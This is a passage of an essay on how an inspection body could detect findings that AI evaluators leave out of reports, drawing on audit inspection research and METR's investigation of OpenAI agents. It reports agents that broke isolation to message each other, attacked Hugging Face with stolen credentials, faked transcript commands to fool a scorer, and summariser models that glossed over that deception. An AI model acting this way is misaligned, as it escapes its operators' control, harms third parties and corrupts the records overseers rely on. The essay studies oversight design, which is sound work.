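| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

Both models found more of the faulty tasks than Amazon's team, and both raised more false alarms. The comparison may slightly favor the models, because Kirgis and colleagues started from automated flags before checking each task by hand. Two of them also work at Transluce. Even so, removing the 25 tasks they found faulty changed the conclusion, raising the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. An inspector who only checked the original figure against the scores would have found nothing wrong.

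False alarms matter more when the problem is rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged nine of the 25 sound tasks, or 36%. At the same rates on AISI's 122 runs, it would have caught nine or ten of the ten affected runs and flagged about 40 of the other 112, so only about one alarm in five would have been real. But the inspector would have had about 50 transcripts to read instead of 122. This is only an illustration, since a scanner could do better or worse at spotting an attack on a stranger than at spotting a badly written airline task.

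Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts looking for a few serious incidents to design the search to avoid misses, since a person can check every alarm. They also recommend testing the rubric against human judgements on transcripts not used to write it. The International Network likewise tells evaluators to validate scanners against human labels, and suggests combining several scanners or rubrics.

Validation has to include transcripts that the monitor did not flag. In METR's check for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about half of the monitor's alarms were real. To learn how much cheating the monitor missed, someone would have to read a sample of the 358 runs it did not flag.

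Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that software of this kind brings back the problem it is meant to solve, since somebody must now evaluate the scanner. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that makes an unreliable agent can still be a competent reader, and that reading costs little compared with running more tests. I think they are right when the question is narrow and the rubric has been tested, but it is less clear that their reply holds for an inspector who doesn't know what she is looking for.

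### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR was in roughly that position in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, some impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened, and published their conclusions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

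They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three people couldn't have read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing credits, and METR estimates it used about $400,000 of them, or around $300 per transcript. Hollin's 228 transcripts would cost about $70,000 at the same rate, though transcripts of one-hour runs should be a good deal shorter.

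The agents made the investigation possible, but METR calls them "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and METR did not realise this for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the agent summarising this didn't make the deception clear.

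GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved, which may not have helped. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie. An inspection body could reduce this risk by using a model from a developer with no stake in the file.

METR's experience and the results from τ-Bench are compatible. The models did well when they answered one well-defined question about each task, and badly when they had to decide which parts of an enormous record mattered. An inspector looking for omitted findings has a task somewhere in between. She has the published report, so she can check each transcript for anything that contradicts a given sentence in the report.

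OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which an audit firm can't do in a PCAOB inspection. METR dates the formal scope from June 26 to July 13, with almost all the transcripts from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. Either way, OpenAI chose the dates, and it excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the scope. METR also doesn't regard six days as enough to learn everything it would like to know. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it acknowledged that a full independent investigation of such an incident, covering its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

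### Judging that the omission was unjustified

An evaluator is right not to publish many of its results, so an inspector looking for an omitted finding has to apply the test of materiality. This takes expertise that the evaluator may have and the inspector may lack. METR's staff found many of the messages in the Hugging Face case hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. An inspector who visits for a week could easily mistake a debugging run for a suppressed result.

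The inspector does not have to settle every scientific question, though. Anyone can see that Hollin's report gave no reason for the omission. If Hollin had written that it also tried a four-hour limit but had too few runs to draw a conclusion, the inspector would have no omission to report, whatever she thought of Tomas's statistics. She could also put her suspicion to Hollin in writing, as PCAOB inspectors do with a comment form, and let Tomas answer before deciding.

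The Hugging Face investigation shows what an inspector might find. METR sent OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. An inspector comparing the two versions would find dozens of differences and a stated reason for them. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers of that version cannot check this claim, but an inspector with both versions could do so in a few days.

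The hardest cases would be borderline material results, where two competent inspectors might disagree. If inspectors accused evaluators of omitting results too readily, evaluators would start publishing everything, and readers would have trouble finding the results that mattered.

### Multiplying the conditions

The figures that follow are invented, and they show only how the conditions combine. Suppose that evaluators publish 12 reports a year, one of which has an omitted finding, and that inspectors choose three at random. Suppose also that the evaluator has kept the record with probability 0.9, that the inspector notices the finding with probability 0.8, and that she can judge the omission unjustified with probability 0.7. The chance of detecting the omission is then

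0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.126,

or about 13% a year. With one omission every year, the chance of detecting at least one of them over five years is 1 − 0.874⁵, or about 49%.

| Change to the illustration | Chance in one year | Chance of at least one detection in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13% | 49% |
| The record always survives | 14% | 53% |
| The inspector always notices the finding | 16% | 58% |
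| The inspector can always judge it | 18% | 63% |
| Inspectors open six files a year | 25% | 77% |
| Inspectors open all 12 files | 50% | 97% |
| The record survives one time in five | 3% | 13% |
| The record survives one time in five, and inspectors open all 12 files | 11% | 45% |

Selection has the largest effect on the yearly chance. Opening every file would add nearly 38 percentage points, compared with about five for perfect judgement, because the selection figure of 0.25 is the smallest of the four numbers. It is also the one that an inspection body can raise by spending money.

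The last two rows describe an evaluator that usually destroys what it wants to hide. Opening all of its files gives roughly the same result as opening a quarter of an honest evaluator's files. So the selection of files matters most for good-faith omissions, while finding deliberate ones depends mostly on whether the record survives.

The five-year figures are slightly too high because they assume that each year is independent. An inspector who wrongly accepts an evaluator's excuse for leaving out small experiments will probably accept it again the next year. If the record's survival and the inspector's ability to judge it were each decided once for all five years, with the same probabilities, the five-year chance would fall from 49% to about 42%.

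Inspection would give little protection to someone relying on the report on Tern. The 49% is the chance of catching at least one omission, and any particular omission would have only a 13% chance of being found. Inspectors would usually find it months after publication, when the developer had already released the model.

### Detection and deterrence

Inspection could still protect those readers if it changed what Hollin wrote. An evaluator might gain G by leaving a result out, perhaps because the developer will invite it back, and lose L if an inspector finds the omission. On a simple calculation, it will publish the result if L times the chance of detection is greater than G. If that chance is 13%, L has to be about eight times G. If inspectors open every file and the chance is 50%, twice G is enough.

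That calculation uses the evaluator's own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be far from the real chance. The size of the loss depends on what the inspectors can publish and what penalties they can impose. A small evaluator that depends on its reputation might fear a single public finding more than a large firm fears a fine.

Tomas probably made no such calculation, since he thought he was right. Inspection might affect him in a milder way. If he expected an inspector to read the June 3 draft next to the report, including a sentence about the four-hour runs would be less trouble than explaining later why he had left it out. He could also tell Marlowe that the paragraph would be in the file even if it was cut from the report.

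Deterrence is hard to measure. If the inspectors in the illustration found no omissions in five years, the evaluators might have stopped omitting things, but there would also be a 51% chance of finding none if there were one omission every year. To know which was more likely, the body would need to know how good its inspectors were at finding omissions. It could have two teams inspect the same file independently and compare their findings, much as Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of faulty tasks with Amazon's, or it could plant an omission in a practice file and see who found it.

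An evaluator that fears inspection may respond by recording less in its working papers. Inspectors would then find fewer omissions even though the reports might be no better, so they would need some way to tell whether the working papers are complete.

### Checking the file against the developer's logs

An inspector can't tell from a file alone what is missing from it, so she needs a second record that the evaluator doesn't control. Marlowe is the obvious source. Its servers processed every prompt Hollin sent to Tern and probably logged the account, the time and the amount of text. If Hollin had deleted Ines's runs, the logs would still show hours of heavy use in the second week, and the file would have no transcripts to match. Charnock and colleagues mention audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did, as a way for developers to protect secrets when they give evaluators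 deeper access. The same trails could also protect the public by helping inspectors find runs that an evaluator left out of its file.

METR did something similar in the Hugging Face case, where it had the agents' messages from one source and their transcripts from another. It picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can support a claim like that, because if 3% of the messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of tracing all 100 would be under 5%.

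METR had good reason to be careful about completeness. OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion itself. When METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. This set came from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Even then, many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

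Usage logs miss any test that did not go through the developer's servers, such as one on a model whose weights anyone can download. They record when Hollin used Tern but not what for, so a session missing from the working papers might be debugging that someone forgot to note. An inspector with power over evaluators but not developers would also need Marlowe to hand over the logs voluntarily, and Marlowe had asked for the cut.

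### Fixing the record when the run ends

The cryptographic hashes that would show Hollin whether Marlowe had altered a transcript could also show an inspector whether Hollin had altered one. For this to work, someone besides Hollin should hold them too. Hollin's software could compute a hash as each run ended, add a serial number and the previous run's hash, and send the result to the inspection body. The body would learn nothing about Tern, because nobody can work back from a hash to the transcript. But if Hollin later deleted run 143, the body would have a hash with no transcript, and if Hollin edited the run, the transcript would no longer match its hash.

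Hashing each transcript at the end of its run would take almost no effort and would catch the most tempting kind of concealment, where somebody sees a result and then deletes it. It would not catch runs that Hollin made with the software turned off, or show that a transcript is accurate. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were trying to hide their cheating from an automated scorer, and some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All of those it found were small trials and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. A hash taken at the end of such a run would show only that the false transcript had not been changed since.

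Unlike the invoices an auditor examines, a capable AI agent might be able to alter the evaluator's records. The evaluator may therefore need to log the agent's actions from outside the environment it works in, where the agent can't reach the log.

### Plans lodged in advance

Hollin could also send the inspection body its plan, including the one-hour limit and the 30% threshold, before first running Tern. The inspector could later compare the plan with the report. If the plan had included a four-hour test that the report didn't mention, she would know what to ask about without opening any transcripts. She would also see if Hollin had raised its threshold to 35% after seeing the results.

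Of these checks, only the plan can catch a test that Hollin meant to run and then dropped. It can't catch tests that nobody planned, such as Ines's runs, which she thought of in the second week. If planned tests were the only ones evaluators had to report, the plan might even encourage them to treat everything else as exploration. Plans also go out of date quickly when a developer changes the model halfway through, as OpenAI did during METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the plan is most useful with a dated list of changes.

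### Repeating the work

Re-performance means doing part of the evaluator's work again to see whether the result is the same. In the easier version, an inspector rescores Hollin's transcripts and recalculates the 28%. This needs no access to Tern, and it would be easier still if audit procedures were automated and reproducible wherever feasible, as Brundage and colleagues want. It would expose a mistake in the scoring but not a missing transcript.

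Testing Tern again is expensive, but it is the only check that doesn't depend on anybody's records. Even if Hollin had destroyed every trace of the four-hour runs, an inspector who gave Tern four hours on the same networks might see that it did better.

The inspector would first need access to Tern, which Marlowe might have replaced by then. METR could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to the same version of a model, even after the developer replaces it, so that others can replicate their runs. They also see this access as a safeguard against developers publishing only their best runs.

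She would also have to allow for chance. The International Network warns that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the provider groups requests together. The same model can also have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. If Tern's true success rate were exactly the 28% that Hollin reported, and the runs were independent, an inspector who repeated all 200 would still get 30% or more about 29% of the time, which would put Tern over Hollin's threshold. With Ines's 20 runs and a true rate of 45%, she could expect anything from five to 13 successes. A different result on the second attempt is therefore weak evidence that the first report was wrong, and even weaker evidence that Hollin left something out.

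### Tests never run and results never written down

Suppose Hollin had never tried a longer time limit because Tomas suspected he wouldn't like the result. Marlowe's logs would match the file, the hashes would be correct, and the plan would agree with the report. An inspector could notice the missing test only by thinking of it herself, and even then she would have no omitted finding to report.

Results that people see but don't write down are nearly as hard to catch. Suppose Ines was testing Tern by hand on a machine at Marlowe's office, saw it do something alarming, and mentioned it to Tomas over lunch. Marlowe's logs might show the session, but not what she made of it. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of assurance at which auditors could rule out material deception by a developer, but say this is not yet feasible. Ruling out deception by an evaluator is probably not yet feasible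 either.

PCAOB inspectors interview the people who did the work, and an inspector could still ask each member of Hollin's team, separately, whether they had seen anything that wasn't in the file. Ines would have to be willing to answer, and to believe that Marlowe would invite Hollin back afterwards.

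## What the record of audit inspection shows

The estimated chance of an inspector catching Hollin's omission rested on invented probabilities. Real ones would have to come from experience such as that of the PCAOB, which has inspected audit firms since 2003. There is fairly good evidence that its inspections make auditors work harder and deliver more bad news. None of the main studies measures how often inspectors find something that an auditor recorded and then left out of a report. The closest evidence on such omissions comes from medicine.

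The effect of inspection is hard to measure because the PCAOB inspects every US firm that audits public companies, which leaves no uninspected US firms for comparison. Researchers have instead studied the peer reviews that preceded PCAOB inspection, foreign auditors, and differences in how harshly the PCAOB criticised each firm.

### Inspectors and peer reviewers

*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) compares PCAOB inspections with the profession's own peer review programme, which kept running after Congress created the PCAOB. It covers 1,982 peer review reports from 1997 to 2007 and 545 PCAOB inspection reports issued by the end of 2007. Of the peer review reports, 1,918 (96.8%) gave a clean overall verdict and only ten gave an adverse one. PCAOB inspectors don't give an overall verdict, but 295 of their reports (54%) listed at least one serious deficiency.

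Lennox and Pittman warn against reading too much into that contrast, because the PCAOB lists each serious defect in the audits it samples, while peer reviewers listed problems that occurred throughout a firm's work. There is stronger evidence against peer review in the fact that firms chose their own reviewers and were significantly more likely to switch after a bad review. In December 2001, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents.

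Peer reviews still carried some information. Earlier research that Lennox and Pittman build on found that firms with clean reviews gained clients the following year and firms with bad ones lost them. The PCAOB seems to have used the reviews too. Among firms that already had a peer review, 12% of those it inspected in 2004 had a bad one, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in the next two years.

PCAOB reports, however, had no measurable effect on which auditors companies hired. Lennox and Pittman attribute this to the fact that the PCAOB, unlike peer reviewers, didn't publish overall verdicts or quality control criticisms. They conclude that the public knew less about audit firms under the PCAOB, even though its inspectors were more independent.

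The PCAOB was also slow to report, issuing its reports an average of 8.5 months after the inspectors finished their visit. At that pace, an inspector who finished with Hollin's file in August would report the following spring, when few people would still be using Tern.

### Whether audits got better

Auditors warn investors mainly through going-concern opinions, which mean that a company may not survive much longer, and adverse opinions on internal controls, which mean that it has a serious weakness in how it keeps its accounts. Clients dislike both, and an auditor who issues either risks losing the client. These opinions are therefore a rough stand-in for the results that an AI evaluator might be tempted to leave out.

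Some foreign governments don't allow the PCAOB to inspect their accounting firms, even when those firms audit companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, so it is less likely that the auditors open to inspection were already better.

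The improvement extended to audits that the PCAOB did not oversee. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) found that, across 55 countries, a foreign auditor's first inspection improved its audits of clients not listed in the United States. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, used the same kind of spillover as a natural experiment, matching companies whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected with similar companies. If evaluators responded in the same way, inspecting Hollin's published work might also improve its confidential work for governments, which the inspectors might never see.

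The most informative study within the United States is DeFond and Lennox's *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2017. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at audits of internal controls, because auditors were issuing fewer and fewer adverse opinions and the SEC suspected them of missing problems. DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 opinions on internal controls for fiscal years 2010 to 2013 to test whether audit firms that drew more criticism in their inspection reports then issued more adverse opinions.

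Firms with internal control deficiencies in more of their inspected audits were more likely to issue adverse opinions. A client's predicted chance of receiving one was 2.0% at a lightly criticised firm, with deficiencies in 2.7% of its inspected audits, and 5.2% at a heavily criticised firm, with deficiencies in 38.5%. These firms are at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the comparison is a wide one, but three more adverse opinions per hundred clients is a substantial increase from two.

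DeFond and Lennox give good evidence that the additional adverse opinions were deserved, rather than issued just to please the inspectors. The increase also appeared among companies whose accounts later proved wrong, which almost certainly did have weak controls. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no effect on its internal control opinions. The large firms also charged higher fees afterwards, as one would expect if they were doing more work.

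The study is limited because inspectors chose many of the audits for their apparent risk, and because the firms differ in ways that statistical controls may not capture. In the published version (2017), DeFond and Lennox also acknowledged that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve US audits.

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, found that when inspectors reported a deficiency in an audit, the audit firm put more effort into that audit and into others by the same office or partner. The client also became more likely to change auditors. This is consistent with Lennox and Pittman's finding that companies ignored inspection reports, because the published reports don't identify the deficient audits, but a company can learn from its auditor that its own audit was deficient.

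Passing an inspection had the opposite effect. Audit quality fell the next year, and hours fell two years later. Aobdia suggested in Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* that teams relax because the PCAOB is less likely to return to an audit that has just passed. He concluded that in several instances firms and clients drift towards doing just enough work to avoid a finding. An evaluator might do the same. If Hollin had been keeping every transcript and an inspector praised a file that held half of them, Hollin might stop keeping the rest.

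### Whether investors trusted the accounts more

Inspection could improve audits without investors noticing, so Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to test whether they noticed. A company's share price moves when it announces profits that differ from analysts' forecasts. If investors trust the figures more, a surprise of the same size should move the price further.

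The main comparison was between 4,289 companies with US auditors and 579 foreign companies on US exchanges whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. After inspections began, price responses to earnings surprises rose by almost 20% for the first group relative to the second. The effect came mostly from profitable companies, which fits earlier research showing that investors react little to the size of a loss.

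The obvious rival explanation is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced many other reforms at about the same time. Gipper and colleagues found that the effect was stronger among companies exempt from the Act's rule on auditing internal controls, which is a good reason to doubt that the rule caused it. They also ran a separate test on clients of small US auditors, which the PCAOB phased in over three years, so that they could compare companies whose auditors it had already inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting. Price responses rose there too. (Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, though the PCAOB didn't fund the study.)

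Still, these are measures of belief, and investors might trust audited accounts more because an inspector exists, without knowing whether the inspector catches much. The public might likewise start to trust AI evaluators' reports before anyone knows whether inspectors can find omissions.

### What the studies leave untested

These researchers measured opinions, effort, fees and prices. None of them compared an audit file with the published report to see what the report left out. More adverse opinions could mean that auditors found more problems, became more willing to report them, or both. Only a greater willingness to report would help with Ines's four-hour runs, which Hollin had already found.

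DeFond and Lennox come nearest to separating the two. They found two kinds of deficiency in internal control audits. In about 17% of inspected audits, the auditor had not tested the controls properly, and in about 2%, the auditor had detected a weakness but had not properly judged how serious it was. The four unresolved errors in Larkfield's file are roughly of the second kind, and so, more loosely, is Tomas's decision to drop the four-hour runs. Adverse opinions increased after each kind of criticism, so inspection may well have made auditors report more of the weaknesses they already knew about.

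However, that 2% does not measure how often auditors failed to issue an adverse opinion when they should have. The inspectors criticised how auditors had reached their decisions, but in this sample they never concluded that an adverse opinion was missing. Some of the weaknesses were probably trivial.

Inspections have sometimes led to corrections in published audit opinions and financial statements. In the PCAOB's 2017 inspection of PwC, inspectors found problems in 13 of 55 audits, according to Compliance Week's *PwC shows uptick in audit deficiencies in latest report*. PwC then changed some of its published opinions on internal controls to adverse, and one client adjusted its financial statements. Among 316 early inspection reports on small firms, 22 disclosed that the inspection had led a client to restate its accounts, according to research that Lennox and Pittman cite. These corrections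 are real successes, but they don't show that the auditors knew the published versions were wrong.

### Antidepressant trials that went missing

In medicine, researchers have compared the private records with the published ones. A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the plan for each trial and the outcome it was meant to measure. FDA staff analyse the data themselves. The company may also publish the trials in medical journals, where most doctors would read about them.

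In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews with the published literature for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The comparison covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's judgement of the result | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if favourable | Not published |
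| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Unfavourable or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 74 trials, 51 were published, and 48 of those (94%) were apparently favourable. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) favourable. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective, on average, than the FDA's data did.

The 11 trials in the fourth column are most like omitted findings in AI evaluation. In each, the published article conveyed a favourable outcome that the FDA's reading of the same trial didn't support. The 22 unpublished trials are more like an evaluation that ends without a report. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from companies and authors not submitting papers and how much from journals rejecting them.

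These figures shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI evaluators, because the drug companies were reporting on their own products and an outside evaluator has less to gain from a good result. But an evaluator that wants the developer to invite it back may have some of the same incentive. The earlier illustration, in which one report in 12 omitted a finding, may be optimistic. About one in five of the published antidepressant trials (11 of 51) misrepresented the result. At that rate, 12 evaluation reports a year would include two or three omissions. Inspectors who opened three files at random, with the same invented odds of success as before, would catch at least one omission in about 24% of years if there were two and 34% if there were three.

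The FDA had held the evidence for years before Turner and colleagues counted the discrepancies between its files and the journal articles. Its job was to decide whether to approve the drugs, not to check what journals published about them. An inspection body for AI evaluators could miss similar discrepancies if it checked their files only for good practice and never compared them with the published reports.

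### How KPMG and Deloitte Brazil cheated

Expecting an inspection can change what auditors put in their files, even when nobody breaks a rule, but the studies of inspection assume that it doesn't. Audit firms also inspect their own work, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that these internal inspections are often predictable. Teams concentrate their effort on the audits that the firm ends up choosing, and return to their previous level of effort after a favourable rating.

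The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in June 2019. According to its order, PCAOB inspectors had been finding many deficiencies in KPMG's audits, and senior staff responsible for audit quality tried to improve the inspection results by obtaining the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and one who still worked at the PCAOB. KPMG staff then reviewed the listed audits and revised some of the working papers after the firm had issued its opinions. The scheme came to light in 2017, after someone inside KPMG reported it.

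At the time, auditors had 45 days to assemble a file, which made late changes easier to pass off as ordinary tidying. If Dunmore Pratt had known that the PCAOB wanted the Larkfield file, the manager could have written up the four errors before the file closed. The inspectors would then have seen a file that looked sound and learned nothing about the other 139 clients.

If inspectors opened every evaluator's file each year, a stolen list of inspection targets would be worthless, but every evaluator would know that an inspector was coming. Inspection would then depend on records that evaluators couldn't secretly improve. This is the purpose of sending the inspection body a hash of each transcript when the run ends.

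In December 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, the largest penalty it had imposed up to then, and also punished 12 of the firm's former partners and staff. The firm had issued false audit reports on an airline's 2010 accounts. Before an inspection in 2012, long after the files had closed, partners had junior staff alter the working papers to hide what had gone wrong. Some of those involved later gave false testimony to PCAOB investigators.

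The case supports the view that altering records is riskier for an evaluator than leaving something out, since the cover-up made the original failure much worse. It also shows that some people alter records anyway. Nobody knows how many firms have done so without being caught, so these two cases can't show how common the practice is.

Hollin would find it harder to alter 228 transcripts than an auditor would to rewrite a memo, because the transcripts are long and Marlowe has its own logs. But Tomas could write a backdated note in five minutes that gave a convincing reason for cutting the four-hour runs. Hashes of the transcripts wouldn't expose the note, so Hollin would have to send hashes of its notes and drafts as well.

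### Why the deficiency rate fell to 8%

The KPMG case also involved a PCAOB employee, so inspectors are not automatically more trustworthy than the firms they inspect. In 2026 a more serious doubt arose about the PCAOB itself. The share of inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, was 26% in both the 2022 and 2023 inspections, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

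| Firm | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ernst & Young | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 16% | 9% |
| Deloitte | 14% | 9% |

The figures for individual firms come from Jenkins (2026), *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?*. They average 9% for 2025, one percentage point higher than the combined rate George Kramer gives on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

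Kramer, a lawyer who worked in the PCAOB's general counsel's office for 12 years, thinks the fall is too large to take at face value. Inspectors looked at 64 audits per firm, and he calculates that a fall like Ernst & Young's would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times, and the fall for the four firms together once in 14,000. (Kramer used Anthropic's model Claude for the calculations and checked them himself.) He adds that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, not 8%, and that the PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but nothing to explain this one.

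In 2025 all four reports carried the same date. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and Ernst & Young's July 22, although the PCAOB released them together on August 13. Kramer infers from the different dates that firms may have contested the findings, and that either the PCAOB's board removed some that its staff had proposed or the SEC overturned some on review. He thinks the first explanation is more likely, because the PCAOB normally has to publish a redacted report while the SEC considers a challenge, and none appeared.

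Kramer also notes that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, the firm with the sharpest fall. He doesn't claim that any of them intervened. He asks the PCAOB and the SEC to confirm that all three stayed out of decisions about their former employer.

He admits that he can prove little of this and that his theory means "piling one speculation on top of another" about a process he can't see. But he considers it even more speculative to suppose that all four firms made huge improvements at once.

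Ernst & Young told CFO Dive, as Jenkins reports, that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI and data analytics. The firm also cut unnecessary steps and concentrated on the riskiest parts of each audit. This simpler explanation is plausible for Ernst & Young, whose rate had already come down from 37% in 2023. But it doesn't explain why KPMG, PwC and Deloitte all improved in the same year, unless they made similar changes.

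Kramer's theory would require the board or the SEC to have removed every Part I.A finding from about nine Ernst & Young audits. The firm's 5% deficiency rate means that about three of 64 audits were deficient. If the rate had fallen by only nine points, as it had the year before, there would have been about 12. The removals could have happened, but they would have left extensive records.

A third possibility is that the inspectors changed what they looked for or how strictly they judged it. In DeFond and Lennox's data, the share of inspected Big Four audits with internal-control deficiencies rose from about 4% in 2010 to 33% in 2013, after the PCAOB told inspectors to concentrate on internal controls. The auditors' work probably hadn't become that much worse in three years. If closer attention can raise the rate that much, laxer inspection could lower it just as quickly, even if no one deleted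 a finding.

This last explanation seems at least as likely as Kramer's, though the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A deficiency rate depends on both the auditors' work and the inspectors' judgment of it, and outsiders can't separate the two. If a body inspecting AI evaluators reported fewer omissions each year, readers would have the same difficulty.

Kramer suspects that the PCAOB omits findings from its published reports, as an evaluator might. Comparing the reports with the staff's draft findings would test this, but the law keeps the drafts confidential. Kramer suggests that the firms' own clients could ask for them, since the PCAOB has said that nothing stops a firm from sharing inspection findings with a client's audit committee. Congress could ask too.

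### The fight over the PCAOB's future

Kramer became suspicious because of what was happening to the PCAOB. Its independence has always depended on the SEC, which appoints its board and approves its budget. Lennox and Pittman noted in 2010 that audit firms had no say over their inspectors and that the PCAOB had its own secure funding. Those protections work against pressure from auditors, but not against a government that wants a weaker inspector. The attempt to abolish the PCAOB in 2025 failed in the Senate, but the SEC could replace most of the board and shrink the staff without a new law.

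The PCAOB's budget rose by 40% between 2022 and 2025 and fell by 9% for 2026, according to Christina Ho, the former board member who wrote the Cato Institute article. She considers even the 2026 budget excessive and notes that the 2025 budget was larger than that of the federal agency that regulates the US derivatives market.

Ho's main criticism of inspections is that they measure paperwork. She writes that inspectors often record a deficiency when an auditor can't show that it followed a procedure, even if it reached the right conclusion by other means. As evidence, she points out that deficiency rates rose while companies restated their accounts less often.

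That is a reasonable challenge to a regulator that spends heavily on file reviews, but fewer restatements don't prove that audits are fine. A company restates its accounts only if someone discovers the error, and a poor audit makes discovery less likely. Paperwork also matters more for this question than for Ho's. An auditor with bad records may still have given investors the right answer, but an inspector looking for omitted findings depends almost entirely on the records.

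Ho would prefer Congress to merge the PCAOB into the SEC within three years. If that doesn't happen, she wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control systems and to open fewer files at firms whose systems work. Soyoung Ho (2026), in *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, reports that some of these changes are already under way. In May 2026 the PCAOB announced an Inspections Modernization Council to advise on the new approach, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* (2026).

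Many audit firms support the change. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that RSM told the PCAOB that inspectors should ask whether auditors used sound judgement, not dwell on "documentation formalities or minor technical departures". The PCAOB's investor advisers also wanted inspectors to focus on the most serious risks, but the risks they named were auditors based in China and the growth of private capital. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the board to protect auditors' independence as private equity firms buy into accounting firms.

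Reviewing fewer files at firms with good quality control systems would save money, but it fits badly with the research. Aobdia found improvements that followed criticism of particular audits, and DeFond and Lennox found improvements that followed from the share of inspected audits with deficiencies. Aobdia also found that audit teams reduced their effort after a clean inspection, when the PCAOB was less likely to return. Fewer file reviews would give a whole firm the same reason to reduce its effort.

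## Who could inspect AI evaluators, and what they could publish

No official body inspects AI evaluators' files the way the PCAOB inspects auditors' files. Researchers have proposed creating one since at least 2022, and in 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on auditing AI companies. The proposals go further than the laws, which mostly cover who may audit and what a developer must publish afterwards.

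### Proposals for an overseer

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about audits of algorithms such as software that screens job applicants. In one of its examples, HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned its own audit, controlled the scope, announced the results through its publicity staff, and made anyone who wanted to read the audit sign a non-disclosure agreement.

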